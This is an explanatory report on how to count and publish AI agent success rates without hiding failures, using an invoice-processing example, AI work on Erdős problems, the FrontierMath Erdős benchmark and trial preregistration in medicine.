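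The survey *Terminal Agents* says that when a run goes wrong and then recovers, the failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs show more about recovery than the commands that finally work. It adds that keeping only successful runs can remove what a model needs to learn diagnosis. But it warns that training on failures has its own problems, including unreliable labels and models that learn to repeat repairs endlessly.

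*ReTerm* (2026) avoids part of this problem by turning failures into successes. It saves the history and the state of the computer from a model's failed attempts, collects recoveries from them, and keeps only those that pass the task's test. It also discards recoveries that break the rules or repeat commands without learning from them. The final set has about 10,000 runs, each of which contains a failure and ends in success. The set may be good for teaching recovery, but its 100% success rate is meaningless because failed recoveries were removed.

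### One register, several collections

A company can register every run, keep the full logs, and select a separate set of runs for each of these purposes. Suppose the invoice company has 1,000 runs in its register. The outcome check shows that 700 succeeded and 300 didn't, a success rate of 70%.

| Use | Which runs to keep | Kept | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | All | 1,000 | None |
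| Reflection | All failures and a random 10% of successes | 370 | 630 successes |
| Training on successes | Successes in which the agent followed the rules | 640 | 300 failures, 60 successes |
| Training on good work | Runs with careful checking, whatever the result | 610 successes, 140 failures | 90 successes, 160 failures |

Only the first row gives the success rate directly. The rate appears to be 19% in the reflection set and 100% in the set of successes. Each set should therefore come with a note describing its filter and how many successes and failures it removed. Zhao and colleagues do much of this for their command-line runs.

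Counting rejected runs by reason before discarding them can also show whether the agent is improving. RSI-Dojo compared 100 runs from before the agent was given extra guidance with 100 from after. The share good enough to keep rose from 42% to 56%, and the number of runs that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3.

With the register, crashed and abandoned runs can also trigger reflections. A crashed agent can't review its own work, but the program that closes its entry can prompt a model to write a reflection from the log. If the log doesn't explain the failure, the model should write that the cause is unknown, because a guess would go into later prompts as advice.

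To find harmful advice, the company can record which reflections were in each run's prompt and leave them out of a random half of runs. In the earlier example, 100 runs with the advice would give about 71 successes and 100 without it about 84. The 13-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24 points, which is enough to justify removing the advice or limiting it to small suppliers.

Tasks for testing a newly trained model should stay out of all the training sets, because a model may remember tasks it trained on. Nemotron-Terminal's developers removed any training prompt that shared a sequence of 14 words or word fragments with a Terminal-Bench task. The invoice company could set aside some suppliers at random before selecting any runs for training, and use only those suppliers' invoices to test the new model.

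## Reporting a success rate with all the runs behind it

A company with a complete run register still has to decide which runs go into the success rate it publishes. AI work on open mathematics problems shows how much this choice matters, because the same kind of work is published both as announcements of solved problems and as trials that report every problem attempted.

Much of this work concerns Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogs them on a website. In September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Some are central to a field, while others attracted little attention until the website listed them.

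### Announcements without a count of attempts

Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician who keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, wrote in a post on 17 January that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and that reported failures are less likely than successes to spread on social media. He praised a website where Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successes and failures. From their record, he estimated the tools' true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that would still mean roughly 6 to 12 solutions, which he called impressive, though nearly all were to problems at the easy end.

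That figure is the success rate of the tools available in January 2026. Most attempts on the website were by GPT-5.2 Pro, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems, including the unit distance conjecture in May. The figure is also easy to confuse with Tao's estimate, from the same month, of the share of open problems that were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. He put that share at 1–2%, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

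Anyone recalculating the rate from the website has to choose the right label, because "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution, according to the site's introductory page, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. Reviewers' judgments have separate labels. An "accepted" solution has been verified, but others are "incorrect", "known" from earlier work, or a "technicality" that answers the problem as worded but misses its intent. Some are still "unreviewed", so their outcomes are censored. Counting every "solved" entry as a success would include the silent failures.

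Published papers give a very different impression. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantial help from AI. The papers contained 717 records of named open problems, of which 510 (71%) were labeled fully resolved. A language model took the labels from the authors' descriptions without checking the mathematics. A problem was recorded only if someone posted a paper about it, and few people write a paper about a problem on which they made no progress. The missing failures matter less for the study's purpose, which was to measure how widely mathematicians use AI.

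The largest announcement so far also omits the number of problems attempted. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that addressed 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Assuming all 372 solutions are correct, the model's success rate is 93% if it attempted 400 problems and 9% if it attempted 4,000.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao's article for the International Congress of Mathematicians, lists other things that announcements often omit, including the amount of human help, the computing cost, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

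### What happened to 700 Erdős problems

In one week of December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave all 700 Erdős problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Their paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), reports on the whole set. The agent's AI verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely, and 13 remained.

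The paper's figures account for all 700 problems:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer passed the AI verifier | 488 |
| Answer was fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Graders could not give a clear verdict | 12 |
| Answer was correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Agent found a solution already in the literature | 5 |
| Agent solved the problem, but people later found an earlier solution | 4 |
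| Agent gave the first known solution to all or part of the problem | 4 |

The 13 problems in the last three rows are 1.9% of the 700, close to Tao's figure, but that is higher than the rate at which the agent proves open conjectures. In five cases it found somebody else's solution, which is useful but isn't its own proof. It produced its own correct solutions to eight of the intended problems (1.1%), and only four of those solutions (0.6%) appear to be new. Two of the four settle only part of a problem.

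The 700 problems are also an unsuitable denominator for a proof rate. At least nine had already been solved, and others were so badly worded that a trivial answer satisfied them. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, treats benchmark accuracy and claims about open research problems as different achievements. It also cautions that the cases it reviews don't provide an estimate of research success across the field.

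People also did not grade the 488 answers that the AI verifier rejected. If just 2% of those were correct, the count is missing about ten correct answers. Mathematicians could grade a random sample of the 488 to see whether that is likely.

Counting only the 200 answers with a clear verdict gives different rates again, with 63 (31.5%) technically correct and 13 (6.5%) answering the intended question. Both rates are accurate, but only for answers that had already passed the AI's own check.

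The count of new solutions also depends on when it is made. Feng and colleagues' count fell from nine to four as they and outside experts found earlier solutions or problems with the wording. They say none of the losses came from mathematical errors. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Tao called the AI solution to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of its kind. Feng and colleagues note that people later found an earlier solution to that problem too, though the AI's proof was different. A published rate for novel solutions should therefore include the date of the last literature search.

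The paper takes one of its four solutions, the answer to problem 1051, from a second run. Five mathematicians graded the agent's original answer. Four accepted it, but one considered a key step too loosely argued, and discussion didn't settle the disagreement. The replacement came from a separate experiment on the problems the agent had already solved. The researchers disclose the substitution and include both answers in the published raw output. Without that disclosure, a reader would assume that all 13 answers came from a single sweep.

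Feng and colleagues say they emphasized the failures on Tao's advice. They argue that people who claim AI speeds up science often count only the cases where it saved time and ignore the hours spent checking wrong answers. In their project, the slowest step was finding out whether a correct solution was new and answered the intended question.

### A trial with the problems fixed in advance

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, designed a benchmark to supply the missing denominator. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 paper by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes it. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed the most interesting and difficult of the 652 open problems on his website. Each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

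A model gets one run at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program, which the model can't alter, checks that the proof is valid and that the statement is exactly the one assigned. This prevents the unintended readings that accounted for 50 of Aletheia's answers, provided the Lean statement is faithful to the original conjecture. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean, and the other 50 came from an existing public library.

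A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. It disproved conjecture 74 for $218 and proved conjecture 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

In fact, Astra resolved three conjectures in that run. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, runs that stopped at the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof of conjecture 1 because it had cost $405, which was over the limit. Including it would have raised Astra's score from 2.9% to 4.4%. Excluding it keeps the comparison with the other models fair, but not perfectly so, because Astra paced its work by a budget display that overstated how much money was left.

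A failure in this benchmark means that the model didn't produce a verified Lean proof within the budget, though it may still have found the right argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. An AI's written solution was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

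Two successes are too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a 3% chance on each conjecture would resolve none of the 68 about one time in eight, so a single score of zero is weak evidence that a model is worse than Astra. Epoch's repeated runs are stronger evidence. Astra resolved conjecture 74 in all six of its runs and conjecture 126 in all four, and each of the ten runs cost less than $300. The other four models failed on both, although each tried only once.

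The choice of problems also affects what 3% means. The paper cites an earlier trial that ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in the public Lean library and resolved nine, or 2.5%. That is close to Astra's rate, but the 353 included easier variants and parts of problems, and the 68 exclude any problem that AI had already solved by August. The similar percentages therefore don't show that progress had stalled.

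### Three success rates from the same work

Epoch also gave Astra further runs, many with larger budgets or a different agent setup. These are the results across all its runs, including the benchmark run:

| Conjecture | Runs that resolved it | Cost of each resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
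| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The remaining seven conjectures presumably had only their benchmark run. Depending on the rule, this work yields three quite different success rates:

| Rule | Count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only conjectures with a solution to announce | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Count a conjecture as solved if any run resolved it | 5 of 68 | 7.4% |
| Count one run per conjecture, within the fixed budget | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |

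The 7.4% is a share of all the conjectures, including those Astra never resolved, but this kind of rate tends to rise with the number of runs. A model with a one-in-three chance of resolving a conjecture on each run has about a 70% chance of resolving it at least once in three runs (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). Anyone reporting such a rate should give the number of runs per task next to it. Epoch AI says that the additional runs are not a benchmark score.

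First Proof, another trial in mathematics, tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems. That 70% is the share of problems solved by at least one of the four systems, not the success rate of any one system.

Astra succeeded in 14 of about 199 runs, a per-run rate of 7.0%. That rate gives extra weight to conjecture 74, which Astra attempted six times and resolved every time. Averaging the success rates of all 68 conjectures gives 4.7%.

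These counts all exclude runs that infrastructure failures ended before a verdict. Adamczewski and Bloom mention leaving them out of the additional results but don't say how many there were. If there were 20, Astra's success rate per run started would be 6.4%. The exclusion probably favors Astra slightly, because unsuccessful runs usually continue until they reach their limit, which gives the infrastructure more time to break down. It has little effect on the 7.4% figure, whose denominator counts conjectures rather than runs.

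The choice of rule affects the costs even more than the rates. The cheapest resolutions of each of the five conjectures cost $1,586 in total, while all the runs together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. Epoch puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolution, but that seems to count each run only up to $300. The 65 runs that reached the limit actually spent $545 to $572 each, so they alone cost about $36,000.

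Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. This 25% is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts other people made. The page avoids the problem by listing benchmark results, Epoch's other runs and outside solutions separately.

Future models may learn the published solutions during training. Epoch's remedy is to remove conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair to newer models, but it removes older models' successes. Without the 17 solved conjectures, Astra's benchmark result becomes 0 of 51. The full-list score should therefore be reported alongside the filtered one.

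### Registering trials before the results are known

Researchers in medicine and psychology have had longer to deal with unreported failures than AI researchers have. They can register a study before they have results by stating publicly what they will test and how they will judge the outcome.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and name the main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. The comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the whole drop, since ordinary treatment may also have improved and left new drugs less room to help.

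In psychology, some journals go further and accept a study, known as a registered report, based on its plan, before anyone collects the data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, as did 44% of the registered reports. Part of this gap may come from the choice of hypotheses, because many registered reports repeat studies whose findings people doubted.

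AI trial organizers can copy much of this. Before the first run, they can publish the tasks, the model version, the number of runs, the budget and the success condition, and commit to reporting every task.

But registration is easier to get around for AI runs than for medical trials. Testing a drug on hundreds of patients takes years, so researchers can hardly run the trial in private first. A run on an Erdős conjecture costs a few hundred dollars and takes a few days at most. A company could try all 68 conjectures, solve numbers 74 and 126, register only those two, then run them again and report a perfect score. Having an outsider choose the tasks or asking the company to disclose earlier runs makes this harder. Epoch announced its list together with the first scores, so readers have to trust that the list was final before those runs began. For models released later, the public list is a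 form of registration.

A model's failure to prove a conjecture is evidence about that model with that budget and very little evidence about the conjecture, whereas a well-designed trial that finds no benefit is evidence about the drug. Some of the 172 unsuccessful runs may also have failed by chance. If Astra has a 20% chance of resolving a particular conjecture on each run, it will still fail three times in a row about half the time.

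Individual tasks in everyday work can't be registered in advance. The invoice company doesn't know in January which invoices will arrive in March. It can still set the success condition, the limits and the formula for the success rate in advance, and have each task added to the run register as it arrives.

### A reporting table

Anyone publishing a success rate can copy the first column of this table. The second column uses the invoice company's audited month, and the third uses Astra's benchmark run:

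| Item to report | Invoice agent, one month | GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, and who chose them | Invoice jobs that staff gave the agent | 68 conjectures chosen by Bloom |
| Runs started | 200 | 68 |
| Success condition | Accountant accepts the result | Verified Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 |
| Delivered, met the condition | 112 | 2 |
| Delivered, did not meet it | 18 | 1, which cost $405 |
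| Failed with an error | 0 | none reported |
| Abandoned, with causes | 43: 25 at the step limit, 18 stopped by users | 65 at the spending limit |
| Crashed | 12 | none reported |
| Unknown | 15 | none reported |
| Exclusions, with reasons | None | None from this run |
| Retries | Each counts as a new run | None counted; about 130 further runs reported separately |
| Budget per run | 100 steps, 2 hours | $300, 72 hours; some runs spent up to $572 |
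| Rule for the headline rate | Accepted results ÷ runs started | Resolutions within $300 ÷ conjectures |
| Headline rate | 56% | 2.9% |
| Uncertainty | 56% to 63.5%, depending on the unknown runs | About 0.4% to 10%, from sampling error |

The rows from "delivered" to "unknown" should add up to the number of runs started, including any that the publisher excludes from the rate. Listing the excluded runs again in the exclusions row lets a reader who disagrees with the reasons for excluding them add them back to the rate. The invoice company's range is a worst-case bound on the number of accepted results, some of which may be silent failures.

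If there is room for only one sentence, it should still include the number of runs. The invoice company could write: "The accountant accepted the agent's work in 112 of 200 runs (56%), and the outcomes of 15 others are unknown."
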